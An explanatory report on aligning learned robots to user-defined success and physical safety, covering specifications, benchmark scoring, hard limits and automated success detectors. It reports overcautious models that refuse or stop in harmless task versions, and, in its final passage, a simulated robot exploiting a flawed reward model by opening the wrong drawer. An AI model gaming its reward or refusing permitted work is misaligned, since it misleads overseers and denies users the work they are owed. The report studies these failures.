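# How robots are aligned to what their users count as success and as safe physical behaviour

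## Why a robot's success has to be defined by task and user

Robot alignment is the work of getting a robot to do what its users want, in the way they want it, without injuring anyone or breaking anything. The subject has grown as engineers have changed how they build robots. An older factory robot repeats motions that a programmer fixed in advance, usually inside a cage, and it succeeds when its arm reaches the programmed position. Newer robots run on learned models that turn camera images and instructions into motion. These robots can act in situations that no programmer planned for, so somebody has to define what counts as success.

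When Generalist, a company that trains such models, announced GEN-1 in April 2026, it wrote that success in robotics has no universal definition and is "task-specific, workflow-specific, and ultimately user-defined". Success includes what the robot should not do as well as what it must do, and Generalist suggested that the prohibitions may matter more. The company made these points in one paragraph near the end of the product announcement, without an experiment to support them. It had a practical reason to raise them, since GEN-1 sometimes improvised in ways that not every customer would want, such as shaking a bag to settle an object inside it. The claim fits well with what other laboratories and factories report. But "user-defined" is too narrow, because a robot can also hurt people who are not its users.

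### What runs a learned robot

In robotics, a policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs motor commands. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses three cameras to view a table and controls the joints and grippers of two arms 50 times a second.

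Such policies usually begin with imitation learning, in which people perform the task, often by steering the robot's arms remotely, and training adjusts the policy until it outputs what they did in the same situation. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's plain-language account of the same work, explains why it is hard to make a robot reliable this way. A policy that copies people will sometimes put the gripper slightly wrong. The scene then differs a little from anything in the demonstrations, which makes the next mistake more likely and bigger, so the errors compound. The company estimates that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but that getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

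Reinforcement learning adds trial and error. The robot attempts the task, the attempt earns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a trial $\tau$ that ends at step $T$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right],$$

the average total reward over the trials $\rho_\pi$ that the policy produces. Part of the difficulty lies in finding which action deserves the credit or the blame. Physical Intelligence gives the case of a robot that cannot fit the portafilter, the handled basket for ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The insertion fails, but the real mistake was an earlier grasp at the wrong angle.

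The task, the customer's preferences and safety can affect the formula only through the reward $r_t$, for which Amin and colleagues chose a simple rule. Each step before the last scores $-1$. The last step scores 0 if the trial succeeded and $-C_{\text{fail}}$, a large penalty, if it failed. A trial with $T$ steps before the last therefore scores $-T$ if it succeeds and $-T-C_{\text{fail}}$ if it fails, so training rewards success first and speed second. People judge whether each trial succeeded. The team chose this rule because it suits almost any task, but whatever a customer cares about besides speed must be captured in that yes-or-no judgement. If the person judging does not check for creases, the policy loses no points for a creased shirt.

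Many developers now combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, presents reinforcement learning as a remedy for what imitation handles badly, especially behaviour outside the demonstrations. Physical Intelligence adds a coaching stage between the two, in which a person takes over when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover. Generalist first trained its GEN-1 model on more than half a million hours of physical activity recorded from people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data. It then adapted the model to each task with about an hour of robot data, and also used reinforcement learning.

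Such broad training gives a policy behaviours that no customer asked for. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, Generalist's August 2026 announcement of a successor, reports that models tuned only to place a single block in a bowl sometimes sorted blocks by colour or category. This would please a customer who wanted the blocks sorted, but it would cause a stoppage for one whose next machine takes the blocks in the order they arrive.

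Many systems now have a reasoning model, a higher-level model that plans the steps of a task, calls the policy to carry them out and tracks progress. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes Google DeepMind's version, which plans from a view of the room, uses a vision-language-action model as the policy, and tracks progress until the task is finished. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists knowing when a task is done among the hardest problems in robotics. Both the policy and the reasoning model therefore need the definition of success. If the policy was trained to fold neatly but the reasoning model accepts any flat rectangle of cloth, the robot will move on after a fold the user would reject.

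### The same work under different definitions

Amin and colleagues had to define success separately for each task they measured. A T-shirt or a pair of shorts counted as a success if it was folded and stacked in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. The limit for a button-up shirt was 500 seconds. A double espresso had to be ready within 200 seconds, with every step complete and no critical mistake such as dropping the portafilter or spilling the coffee. A cardboard box had to be assembled from a flat sheet and stacked in under 600 seconds.

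Two details in these lists show that the same result can pass or fail depending on how success is defined. In one experiment with a single orange T-shirt, a fold counted only if the collar faced up. A collar-down fold failed under this stricter rule, though it might have passed in the ordinary laundry test with the same cloth and arms. In the box task, most failures came from running out of time, so a factory with a slower line would have counted some of those boxes as good without any change to the robot.

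A working plant shows more clearly where a time limit comes from. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a humanoid robot that took sheet-metal parts from racks and set them on a welding fixture, where other robots welded them. The plant allowed 84 seconds for the whole cycle and 37 for loading. Figure's target was to have all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles per shift, with no human pausing or resetting the robot. BMW Group confirms the deployment and counts more than 90,000 parts moved. Figure does not publish how often the robot met the requirements, so these figures are weak evidence of how good it was, but they do show what "workflow-specific" means. The 37-second limit comes from the cycle of the machines around the robot and has little to do with sheet metal, so a robot that placed all the parts perfectly but took 60 seconds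 would have failed.

Users can define success differently even when the task and workflow are the same. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu and Peng, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of two people with the same coffee-making robot, one who wants coffee as fast as possible regardless of mess and one who wants none spilled. Bobu and Peng add that a robot may break mugs in the laboratory while it tries new grips, but should be more careful in a home. They conclude that a designer can foresee some of the specifications a robot will meet, but that these need not reflect what its eventual users want. They argue from examples and did not test the claim, though it is hard to see how it could be wrong, since one coffee drinker would accept a fast but messy cup and the other would not.

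### What physical action changes

Software developers also serve users who disagree. A robot's output is motion, however, and that raises the price of a wrong definition.

A robot's movements can have effects that cannot be undone, such as a broken jar or a burn, whereas a user can delete a bad paragraph of text. This matters as much in training as in use, because robots trained with reinforcement learning learn from failed attempts, and a physical robot makes those attempts with real objects.

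The same motion can also be right in one place and wrong in another. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle. The tilt, the flow and the path of the arm are identical whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. He contrasts this with chatbots, whose safety he calls absolute. That contrast is too sharp, since the harm in a chatbot's answer can also depend on who reads it, but he is right about the kettle, where the arm's movement alone doesn't show whether the pour is safe. Ravichadran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, make a similar point that a robot may need to drive differently in a crowded hallway than in an empty one.

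An instruction often contains no sign that carrying it out would be dangerous. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a test of general-purpose AI models as robot controllers, pairs ordinary requests with a danger in the scene. Clearing away a kitchen knife is useful unless the only empty place for it is a child's toy box. Pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker is routine unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid. Alt concludes that no specification of safe behaviour can list every context. Current systems do not reliably handle the unlisted contexts on their own. *EnvTrap* (2026) found that robots which succeed in a safe layout frequently keep the same actions after a change of layout has made those actions hazardous.

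The user's standards are not enough when a robot can affect bystanders, who have given it no instruction, may not know what it is doing, and gain nothing from the task. A customer can accept creases in exchange for speed, but cannot accept a bruise on behalf of someone walking past. Developers already build in some rules that no user sets. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model can bring a robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close, and notes that safety standards for robots working beside people require this.

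### A packing bench for two shops

In this invented example, a two-armed robot at a bench folds clothes and packs orders for two shops. Shop A sells cheap T-shirts and wants the robot to work fast because its parcels have to catch an afternoon van. Shop B sells much more expensive linen shirts and wants no creases. Some orders from either shop include a glass jar. People pass the bench all day on their way to the stockroom.

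The robot can use the same policy for both shops, and in many trials it will make the same movements. It might press down on a full parcel to close the flap, which saves a few seconds with T-shirts but creases the front of a linen shirt and may crack a glass jar. A wide, quick swing of the left arm towards the box is good practice when the aisle is empty but dangerous when somebody is standing there. Shop A's instruction to work fast includes nothing about the jar or the aisle, and the shop's manager wouldn't expect to have to add it.

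### Three kinds of failure

The robot at this bench can fail in three ways. It can leave the job undone, as when a shirt ends up on the floor or the van leaves without the parcel. It can finish the job in a way the user rejects, as when the parcel is closed, addressed and on time but the linen inside is creased. It can also do harm while it works, whether or not it packs the parcel.

These categories are worth separating because they need different judges. Anyone with a camera over the bench can usually see that a parcel is missing. The shop has to decide whether a crease matters, and shops A and B will judge the same shirt differently. Harm may leave no mark on the finished parcel. If the arm struck a passer-by during an otherwise perfect trial, a photograph of the bench afterwards would show a success. Some events fall into two categories and should count under both. A cracked jar, for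 example, spoils the order and also leaves broken glass for someone to pick up.

Reducing one kind of failure can increase another, and speed is the most common source of trouble. Generalist notes that as a robot moves faster, friction behaves differently, camera images blur, and the model has less time to react. Figure describes its central challenge as balancing speed and precision, placing parts to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds. Slowness can also be a problem. When Amin and colleagues tried an alternative training method, advantage-weighted regression, on the same laundry data, the resulting policies had a reasonable success rate but were much slower. Shop B might have been content with such a policy, but shop A would have missed its van.

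Caution can also make a robot less useful. In Alt's tests, the models that did the least harm also showed signs of overcaution, refusing or stopping to ask in versions of the tasks that contained no danger. At the packing bench, a robot that froze whenever anyone entered the aisle would avoid hitting people but would pack very little on a busy day.

These trade-offs are not inevitable. The full method of Amin and colleagues more than doubled the number of successful jobs per hour on the hardest tasks and cut the failure rate roughly in half, so speed and reliability rose together. But both measures used the same definition of success, so these gains are little evidence of improvement in any quality that definition left out.

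Even a sensible measure of success can lead developers to choose the wrong robot for a user. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful fold takes 60 seconds and leaves 95% of shirts uncreased, while a quick fold takes 40 seconds and leaves 80% uncreased. In an hour, the careful fold yields 57 good shirts and 3 creased ones, and the quick fold yields 72 good shirts and 18 creased ones. The quick fold produces more good shirts per hour, even by shop B's standard of a good shirt. Shop B would still refuse it, because 18 customers an hour would receive a creased shirt. Shop B cares about the share of shirts that leave the bench creased, and the robot's developers will not learn that from the words "no creases" unless they ask how many creased shirts are too many.

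## Writing down what counts as success

Shop B's "no creases" is usable only once somebody writes down what a crease is, how many are too many, and what the robot should do with a shirt it can't fold well. These details go in a specification, which is a written statement of what a robot must achieve, what its user would prefer and what it must not do, for one task and one user. Developers need the specification before they train anything, because the people who judge trials and the programs that calculate rewards both have to apply it.

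### The parts of a specification

Listing the people the robot serves and the people it can affect is a useful first step. At the packing bench, the two shops are users. A warehouse owner bought the robot, a worker runs the bench and clears jams, customers open the parcels, and other staff walk past. Asking what each of them would complain about quickly turns up requirements. The worker will say that a stopped arm must not block the tray she needs to reach, a requirement neither shop would have thought of.

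The next part is the end condition, the state of the world when the robot has finished. "The closed parcel is on the conveyor" is better than "pack the parcel" because anyone can check it. Some tasks also need conditions on how the robot got there and when it stops. *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution* (2026), a test of robots in simulated homes, counts a trial as a success only if it meets all of these conditions. In one task, the robot has to look inside a container properly and then leave it open or closed, as the case requires. If the test checked only whether the container was left open or closed, a robot that never looked inside could pass.

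Quality and time come third, stated as measurable quantities. For example, "neat" might become "no crease longer than 3 centimetres on the front of the shirt".

The next step is to list the forbidden actions and states. This list can grow without end, so it helps to borrow a test from *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark for office work rather than robots. Each of its mandatory criteria corresponds to a particular failure with a real consequence. People who disagree about the ideal result can still agree that the failure is real. "Do not press on a parcel that holds a jar" passes this test because broken glass can cut whoever opens the parcel.

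Prohibitions also need numerical thresholds. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets some for household robots. A robot breaks these rules if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle, ends up tilted more than 30 degrees from its original position, or if a chopping board falls or moves more than 10 centimetres. Contact alone is allowed, because a robot that picks something up from a bed will touch the mattress. The researchers chose these thresholds themselves, and a shop would need different ones.

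The last part of the specification covers what the robot does when it cannot finish. Without it, a robot handling a badly twisted shirt may keep trying until the van has gone. The specification should state how many attempts to make, where to leave the goods and who to call.

### A goal written in logic

The most exact way to write an end condition is in formal logic, and the largest collection of such definitions for robots comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR-1K*. They first asked 1,461 people in the United States, recruited through an online work platform, to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted robots to do various activities. Each of the 2,090 activities received 50 ratings. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor were rated highest, and games were near the bottom. Respondents differed widely, with average ratings from 1.9 to 9.3. Only about 6% reported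 a disability, although disabled people are among those whom household robots might help most.

The survey is good evidence about which jobs people would hand over to robots, but it did not cover what would count as doing them well. Li and colleagues got that from lay annotators, who wrote a definition for each of 1,000 activities in a language called BDDL. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), the project's first paper, introduced BDDL and acknowledged that the definition of an activity can differ by time, place or person.

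A BDDL definition lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. The BEHAVIOR task guide prints one for assembling gift baskets, which is close to the work at the packing bench. Four wicker baskets start on a living-room floor. Four candles and four butter cookies are on one table, and four pieces of Swiss cheese and four bows are on another. In ordinary mathematical notation, the goal is

$$\text{inside}(m_k(b),\,b)\quad\text{for every basket } b \text{ and every } k\in\{\text{candle, cheese, cookie, bow}\},$$

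where $m_k$ pairs each basket with a different item of kind $k$. In words, every basket must end up with one of each. It makes no difference which candle goes in which basket, so the robot can reach the goal in many ways, and a simulator can check the result exactly.

However, the goal leaves out most of what a shop would care about. A basket passes even if the cookies are crushed or the bow is under the cheese. The language is "entirely process-agnostic", according to the BEHAVIOR code documentation, so a robot can drop a candle three times and still pass. The annotators could also describe only what the language and the simulator could represent. Li and colleagues removed the task of setting up a nativity scene because its arrangement was too fine for BDDL to describe, and steaming clothes because the simulator lacked the physics. A 3-centimetre crease in linen would probably be hard to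 represent for the same reasons.

### Partial credit and what it hides

A goal with many conditions can give credit for unfinished work. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, an annual competition on these tasks, a trial's score is

$$Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if condition $i$ holds at the end and 0 if it does not. BEHAVIOR's *Metrics* explains that if a goal allows alternatives, such as one apple or two pears on a table, the score uses whichever alternative the robot came closest to completing. A robot that fills the gift baskets but forgets all the bows scores 0.75.

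Partial credit lets a developer see that a robot is improving before it ever finishes a task, but it can badly mislead a buyer. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by the runners-up in the 2026 challenge, reports three rounds of ten simulated trials on the gift-basket task. The average scores were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.625, but the robot completed the task in only two of the 30 trials. Over all 100 tasks, the runners-up's system scored 0.615 in the organisers' private test and fully succeeded 41.2% of the time.

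The choice of measure can change which robot looks better. In the public tests on BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025, the winning team, Robot Learning Collective, beat Comet on partial credit, 0.26 to 0.18, but Comet fully completed more tasks, 14.4% to 11.2%. The winner led narrowly on both measures in the held-out tests, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. A customer who needs whole orders should still look at the full success rate first.

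*Mind2Act World* (2026), another robot benchmark, reports both numbers and lets the partial score reach 100 only when the task is complete. *KWBench* goes further and gives zero if any mandatory criterion fails. Otherwise the score is

$$0.40+0.35\,\bar g+0.25\,\bar i,$$

where $\bar g$ is the share of good-to-have criteria met and $\bar i$ the share of ideal ones. For the packing bench, an uncracked jar would be mandatory and a shirt with its collar facing up would be ideal. No amount of neat folding could then make up for broken glass.

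Rasouli and colleagues tried to make the partial score reflect how a robot handles objects by cancelling the credit for any object it drops or puts down unsafely. In their example, a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but leaves the door open and drops the mixer along the way. It earns 0.75 under the ordinary rule and 0.50 under theirs. Across 20 tasks, the average score of the 2025 winner fell only from 0.256 to 0.239, partly because a robot that fails to pick objects up has few chances to drop them.

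A second version of Rasouli and colleagues' score adds credit for leaving tables, boards and other supporting objects undisturbed, but its results look odd. In the cabbage-cooking task, the winner achieved none of the goals and averaged 1.5 mishaps with supporting objects, yet it scored 0.389 because it got credit for the objects it hadn't disturbed. The researchers' separate count of mishaps is easier to interpret.

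### Speed, deadlines and the next station

Factories and warehouses often define success by throughput, the number of jobs finished per hour. That figure depends on which steps are timed. Generalist reports that GEN-1 folds a box in 12.1 seconds, timed from when the robot touches the box to fold it until the fold is complete. It chose this interval to compare the model fairly with others. Working without a pause, the robot would fold just under 300 boxes an hour. If fetching each flat sheet and moving the finished box away took another ten seconds, the rate would fall to about 163.

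Failed trials also take time. He et al. report an average of 211 seconds per task for their fastest setting, compared with 313 for human demonstrations. That average covers 60 tasks and includes only successful trials, so it is a fair measure of how fast the robot moves when it succeeds, but it leaves out the time a user loses when it fails.

Even an accurate average can hide a missed deadline. Suppose the packing bench has 200 parcels for shop A and 340 for shop B, and packs 60 an hour from 8:00 to 17:00. If it starts with shop B, it finishes those at 13:40 and has packed only 140 of shop A's parcels when their van leaves at 16:00. The robot meets its throughput target exactly, but 60 customers get their parcels late. Without working any faster, it could have avoided this by packing shop A's orders first.

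The next station may also depend on the sequence in which the robot finishes parcels. Suppose a machine after the bench prints address labels in the sequence of shop A's list. If the robot finishes order 12 before order 11, the two customers receive each other's parcels, even though both were packed correctly. An end condition for a single parcel can't detect this mistake, so the specification has to include the sequence. Somebody has to visit the next station to find out that the sequence matters.

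The BEHAVIOR challenge uses a cruder version of a workflow limit, stopping each trial at one and a half times the average length of the human demonstrations, down from twice that length in 2025. Within the limit, its *Evaluation and Rules* uses time and distance travelled only to break ties.

### Instructions in words

Most users will want to tell the robot what they want in plain language, which can express things that BDDL can't, such as "make it look like a present". But the reader has to supply whatever the sentence leaves out. The robot can fill some of those gaps at a later stage, when it learns preferences nobody wrote down.

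A more basic problem is that the user's words may never reach the policy. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 challenge that doesn't read instructions. Instead of a sentence, the policy receives a code for the task, and it learned a separate code for each of the 100 tasks during training. This is sensible for a competition with a fixed list of tasks, but a user who added "and don't crush the cookies" would not change what the policy did. Before relying on an instruction, a user should ask the developer which parts of the system receive it and test whether changing the words changes the behaviour.

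### Limits, targets and preferences

The requirements in a specification differ in importance, so it helps to sort them into hard limits, targets and preferences. If the robot breaks a hard limit, the attempt fails, however well the rest went. A target is a level to reach over many attempts, such as a maximum share of creased shirts. A preference only decides between results that already pass.

The shop or the worker at the bench can change a preference at any time, since the worst outcome is a parcel that somebody likes less. The shop should set the targets together with the developer, because a tighter target may need new training. The shop should also set the hard limits about the goods, in writing.

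Only the person responsible for safety in the warehouse should be able to relax the limits that protect people, and only after a review. No instruction from a shop should override those limits. Making the robot more careful can be much easier, and anyone at the bench, including someone who has just walked in, should be able to stop it.

### When buyer, operator and bystander disagree

The owner wants more parcels an hour, and the worker wants fewer jams to clear. They can negotiate because both see the results and either can raise the issue again, but the person in the aisle has no say. Benchmarks offer little guidance on this conflict. Li and colleagues excluded activities that involve other people or live animals, so their definitions largely describe a robot working alone.

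Besides the bystander's lack of consent, another reason to put safety above the user's choice is that a robot's score can let extra parcels outweigh an injury. Suppose the robot earns one point per parcel and loses 500 for hitting somebody. A faster swing packs 40 more parcels a day but hits a person once every 20 days. Over those 20 days, it gains 800 points and loses 500, so the robot scores higher by swinging faster. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the result, but only until the robot became fast enough for the extra parcels to outweigh that too. Under a hard limit, no number of parcels can offset an injury. The limit also gives people in the aisle a rule they can rely on, whichever shop's order is on the bench.

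There is some evidence for the usual complaint that such limits make robots overcautious. In Alt's tests, the models that did the least harm also tended to refuse or stop when nothing was dangerous. Giving safety absolute priority would, if taken literally, favour a robot that never moved.

Badly drawn limits are part of the trouble. "Stop when anyone is in the aisle" would halt all the work, but "Keep both arms behind the bench edge when anyone is in the aisle" would let the robot go on folding. Rasouli and colleagues reduce false alarms by judging what a contact does to an object. This works less well for people, because someone is already hurt by the time the consequence is visible. Limits for people therefore have to apply earlier, by restricting how close the robot gets and how fast it moves.

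Better wording won't completely remove the trade-off between safety and usefulness. Somebody still has to decide whether the arm should stay 30 centimetres or a metre from a person, and it will move fewer parcels at the larger distance. Usefulness has to count for something in that decision, even if safety has priority. The more defensible way to give safety priority is for people to weigh the two when they set the limit, with somebody representing the passers-by, and not to reconsider it during the shift because a van is late.

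### Two specifications for the packing bench

The table gives a complete specification for each shop. All the numbers are invented, and a real bench would need a risk assessment before anyone wrote its limits.

| Part | Shop A | Shop B | Kind, and who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Shop A and its customers; owner, bench worker, people in the aisle | Shop B and its customers; owner, bench worker, people in the aisle | The owner keeps the list |
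| End condition | Correct goods inside, flap closed, parcel on the conveyor, arms at rest over the bench | The same | Hard limit; the shop |
| Quality | Shirt folded and fully inside; creases allowed | A crease over 3 cm on the front fails the shirt; at most 2 shirts in 100 may leave the bench that way | Target; the shop with the developer |
| Time | 75 seconds per parcel; all orders received by 15:00 on the conveyor by 15:50 | 150 seconds per parcel; ready for collection next morning | Target; the shop with the developer |
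| Sequence | The order of the shop's list, for the label machine | Any, because the worker attaches the labels | Hard limit; the owner |
| Handling | No pressing on a parcel that holds a jar | No pressing on any parcel | Hard limit; the shop, but only the safety officer may relax the rule on jars |
| Safety of people | No arm beyond the bench edge while anyone is in the aisle; stop on touching a person or breaking glass | The same | Hard limit; the safety officer |
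| Appearance | Printed side up | Collar up | Preference; the shop or the worker |
| If it cannot finish | After two failed folds, put the goods in the tray, tell the label machine to skip the order, and continue | After one failed fold, lay the shirt flat and call the worker | Hard limit; the shop with the owner |

Shop B's quality target doesn't require a perfect fold. If the robot creases five shirts in 100 but detects four of them and calls the worker, about one creased shirt in 100 leaves the bench. Shop A's last entry is there because the label machine would put the wrong address on every later parcel if the robot set an order aside without reporting it.

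In one recorded attempt, the robot packs an order from shop A for a single T-shirt. It finishes the fold after 36 seconds, and the camera shows a flat front with the print facing up. The shirt is in the parcel at 49 seconds. At 53 seconds the right gripper presses the flap down for two seconds, and at 64 seconds the parcel reaches the conveyor in its proper place on the list. Nobody has entered the aisle. The worker then opens the parcel as a spot check and finds a 9-centimetre crease across the front of the shirt.

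The attempt passes under shop A's specification because the parcel was on time and in sequence, it held no jar, and shop A allows creases. It fails shop B's specification on two counts, the crease and pressing on the parcel. The crease formed after the camera's last view of the shirt, so nobody at the bench would have known about it without the spot check. The press is visible in the video, which gives shop B a good reason to forbid pressing as well as the resulting crease.

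## Checking automatically whether the robot succeeded

The worker at the packing bench found the 9-centimetre crease by opening the parcel. She can't open every parcel, so most of the robot's work has to be checked by a success detector, a program that judges from sensor data whether a task or step succeeded.

Developers need machine-readable verdicts on whether the robot succeeded. Reinforcement learning requires one for every attempt. According to *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), these usually come from people who label attempts by hand or from engineers' reward formulas, which break easily. While working, the robot uses the verdict to decide whether to retry a failed step or go on to the next one, which is why Google DeepMind (2026) treats success detection as fundamental to autonomy. Developers also need verdicts to count the results, but Chen (2026) points out in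 *RoboJev* that many robot videos carry no record of whether the task succeeded.

### From a weighing scale to a model that watches video

The simplest detector is a rule applied to a sensor reading. A scale under the parcel shows whether the jar is missing, and a light beam across the conveyor shows whether the parcel has arrived. Such rules are inexpensive, and when one is wrong, an engineer can usually see why. But each rule checks only one condition, and a scale can't detect defects such as creases.

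A classifier trained for one task can judge whether the robot succeeded at it. Shop B could label several hundred photographs of folded shirts as acceptable or not and train the classifier on them. Its great advantage is that it would learn shop B's own standard, but it would need new photographs for new products and perhaps for new lighting.

The most flexible detectors are general vision-language models, which read the instruction and judge the attempt from images. Researchers call them reward models when their scores serve as rewards in training. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 of these methods and finds that their outputs mean different things. Some estimate whether the task is done, while others estimate how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, or how many seconds remain. A buyer has to find out what a model's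 score measures, because "70% complete" and "70% likely to have succeeded" call for different responses.

Chen's RoboJev estimates the probability of success. It takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others. It writes no explanation, and instead gives one score, $z_1$, to the answer "true" and another, $z_0$, to the answer "false". The probability of success is then

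$$p=\frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T}+e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}},$$

where the constants $b_0$, $b_1$ and $T$ adjust the output so that it matches real frequencies more closely. A verdict takes about a quarter of a second on one data-centre chip. A thousand verdicts cost about 19 cents, before the cost of handling the video.

### How accurate the general models are

Collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, which makes it hard to teach a model what failure looks like. Lee and colleagues created examples of failure from successful recordings. For example, they kept a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot but changed the instruction to "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. Their models then learned to grade attempts from 1 to 5.

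People checked the grades of all 2,831 attempts in the test. Of the 22 models tested, Lee and colleagues' larger model did best, with an average error of 0.665 of a grade. That error is too large for shop B, where a 5 means the result meets every requirement and a 4 means it misses one minor requirement.

Lee and colleagues also used the verdicts to train a real robot, and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

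| Source of the verdicts | Toy monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, an older Google model | 10% | 45% |

Twenty trials is a small sample, but the gap between 10% and 75% on the monkey task is too large to be due to chance. The robot and the learning method were the same in both cases, so a poor detector can waste most of the training.

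Later models learned from more real failures. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings, many of failed attempts. Because it is hard to score how far a failed attempt got, they also trained the model to predict which of two attempts was better. They tested it on 100 attempts in unfamiliar scenes, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Robometer scored 0.81 and the smaller RoboReward model 0.74. On folding a towel, the task closest to the work at the packing bench, Robometer scored only 0.58. Alarms were also much more likely to be correct in this test than they would be with a robot that seldom fails, because 70 of the 100 attempts were failures.

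Chen's detector, RoboJev, was less accurate in new settings. Chen reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures caught) of 95.2% on 268 attempts by a type of robot it had trained on, but 78.2% on 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots. The model it started from, without the robot training, scored 79.4% on the same 459. The extra training therefore helped on the familiar type of robot, but Chen did not show that it helped elsewhere. He had also looked at the test sets while developing the model, so even the 95.2% may be slightly too high.

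In the hardest test so far, the survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best three picked the most complete of several finished attempts at least three quarters of the time, while guessing would succeed less than half the time. But none reliably detected when a robot lost progress. In one video, a robot knocks over the shelf it has been putting books on, and two of the nine evaluators shown gave it a higher score at the end than before the shelf fell.

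A common test of reward models had helped to hide this weakness. It checks whether the score rises steadily through a video of a successful attempt, so a program that based its score only on elapsed time got a perfect result. Current models are therefore much better suited to sorting finished attempts than to judging the robot from second to second.

### Progress and key moments in Gemini Robotics ER 2

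Google's July 2026 reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can assess video in two ways that a robot can use during a task. According to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, the user sends a video with a question, and the model returns either one of five levels of progress or the time when something happened.

Google reports that the model puts 57.4% of frames in the right progress level (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Guessing would get about 20% if the levels were equally common. The figure doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, so rating a half-folded shirt one level too high counts the same as rating it finished. A robot could use the model's estimate to detect that a fold has been stuck for half a minute and start again. It shouldn't use the estimate to accept a parcel as finished, even if accuracy improved, because the top level starts at 80% and could include a parcel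 with its flap still open.

Moment finding locates the frame in which a key event occurs, such as the point at which to stop pouring coffee. The model did this with 91.3% accuracy, and its answers were off by an average of 0.96 seconds. Any delay before it answers adds to this error. Whether a second matters depends on the task. If coffee flows at 40 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late adds 38 millilitres, enough to overfill a small cup. A scale under the cup would be a better detector. At the packing bench, the robot presses the flap for two seconds, so an error of this size might make it let go halfway through. It could hold on for another second, since that does no harm to a T-shirt.

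*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model, lists success detection among the model's intended uses but forbids safety-critical uses, where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. For example, a warehouse may use the model to check that a robot has put a shirt in a parcel, but may not rely on it to keep the robot's arm away from people.

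### Where detectors go wrong

The camera often doesn't show the detail that determines whether the robot succeeded. About a third of the videos in Liang, Lin and colleagues' test gave only part of the evidence needed to judge the task. None of the 27 evaluators had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient, and most still reported progress when shown pairs of frames with no view of the task. People have the same difficulty but can say so, and the person who labelled 200 videos from the robotics community for Chen marked 65 as too ambiguous to score.

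More cameras help if the model has a separate input for each. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested five such models, and all five did better with three cameras than with a single clear view, even though the main camera of the three was partly blocked. But no camera above the bench can show a shirt inside a closed parcel, which is one reason shop B bans pressing.

The end state can also look right even though the robot did damage on the way. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, told a robot to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three reward models they tested still gave high scores. On a larger set of recordings, the models' rankings matched those of human evaluators on 72–77% of pairs of attempts at simple picking and placing, but on only 52–62% for tool use (guessing would give 50%). Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage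 of recorded bad behaviour, and showing one of the models real videos of failures improved its agreement with people.

Lee and colleagues' five grades describe only the final state, not how the robot reached it, and more data won't fix that. A developer who wants the detector to catch a blow to a passer-by has to ask it a separate question about that and show it the whole video.

A detector may also apply a different standard from the user's. Some of RoboJev's training labels came from other AI models, and Chen kept only the videos for which those models had at least 90% confidence in the outcome. This gives cleaner labels but discards doubtful cases, which probably include a shirt with a 3-centimetre crease. Writing the standard into the instruction may not be enough to fix this. In Liang, Lin and colleagues' test, general vision-language models often detected a dropped object but were much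 worse at detecting one put in the wrong place, even though the instruction named the right place. Shop B should have its own staff judge a batch of shirts and check how often the detector's results match theirs.

Training makes all these errors more serious, because a policy will learn to produce whatever failures the detector wrongly passes as successes. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's assessment as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the middle drawer's state, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

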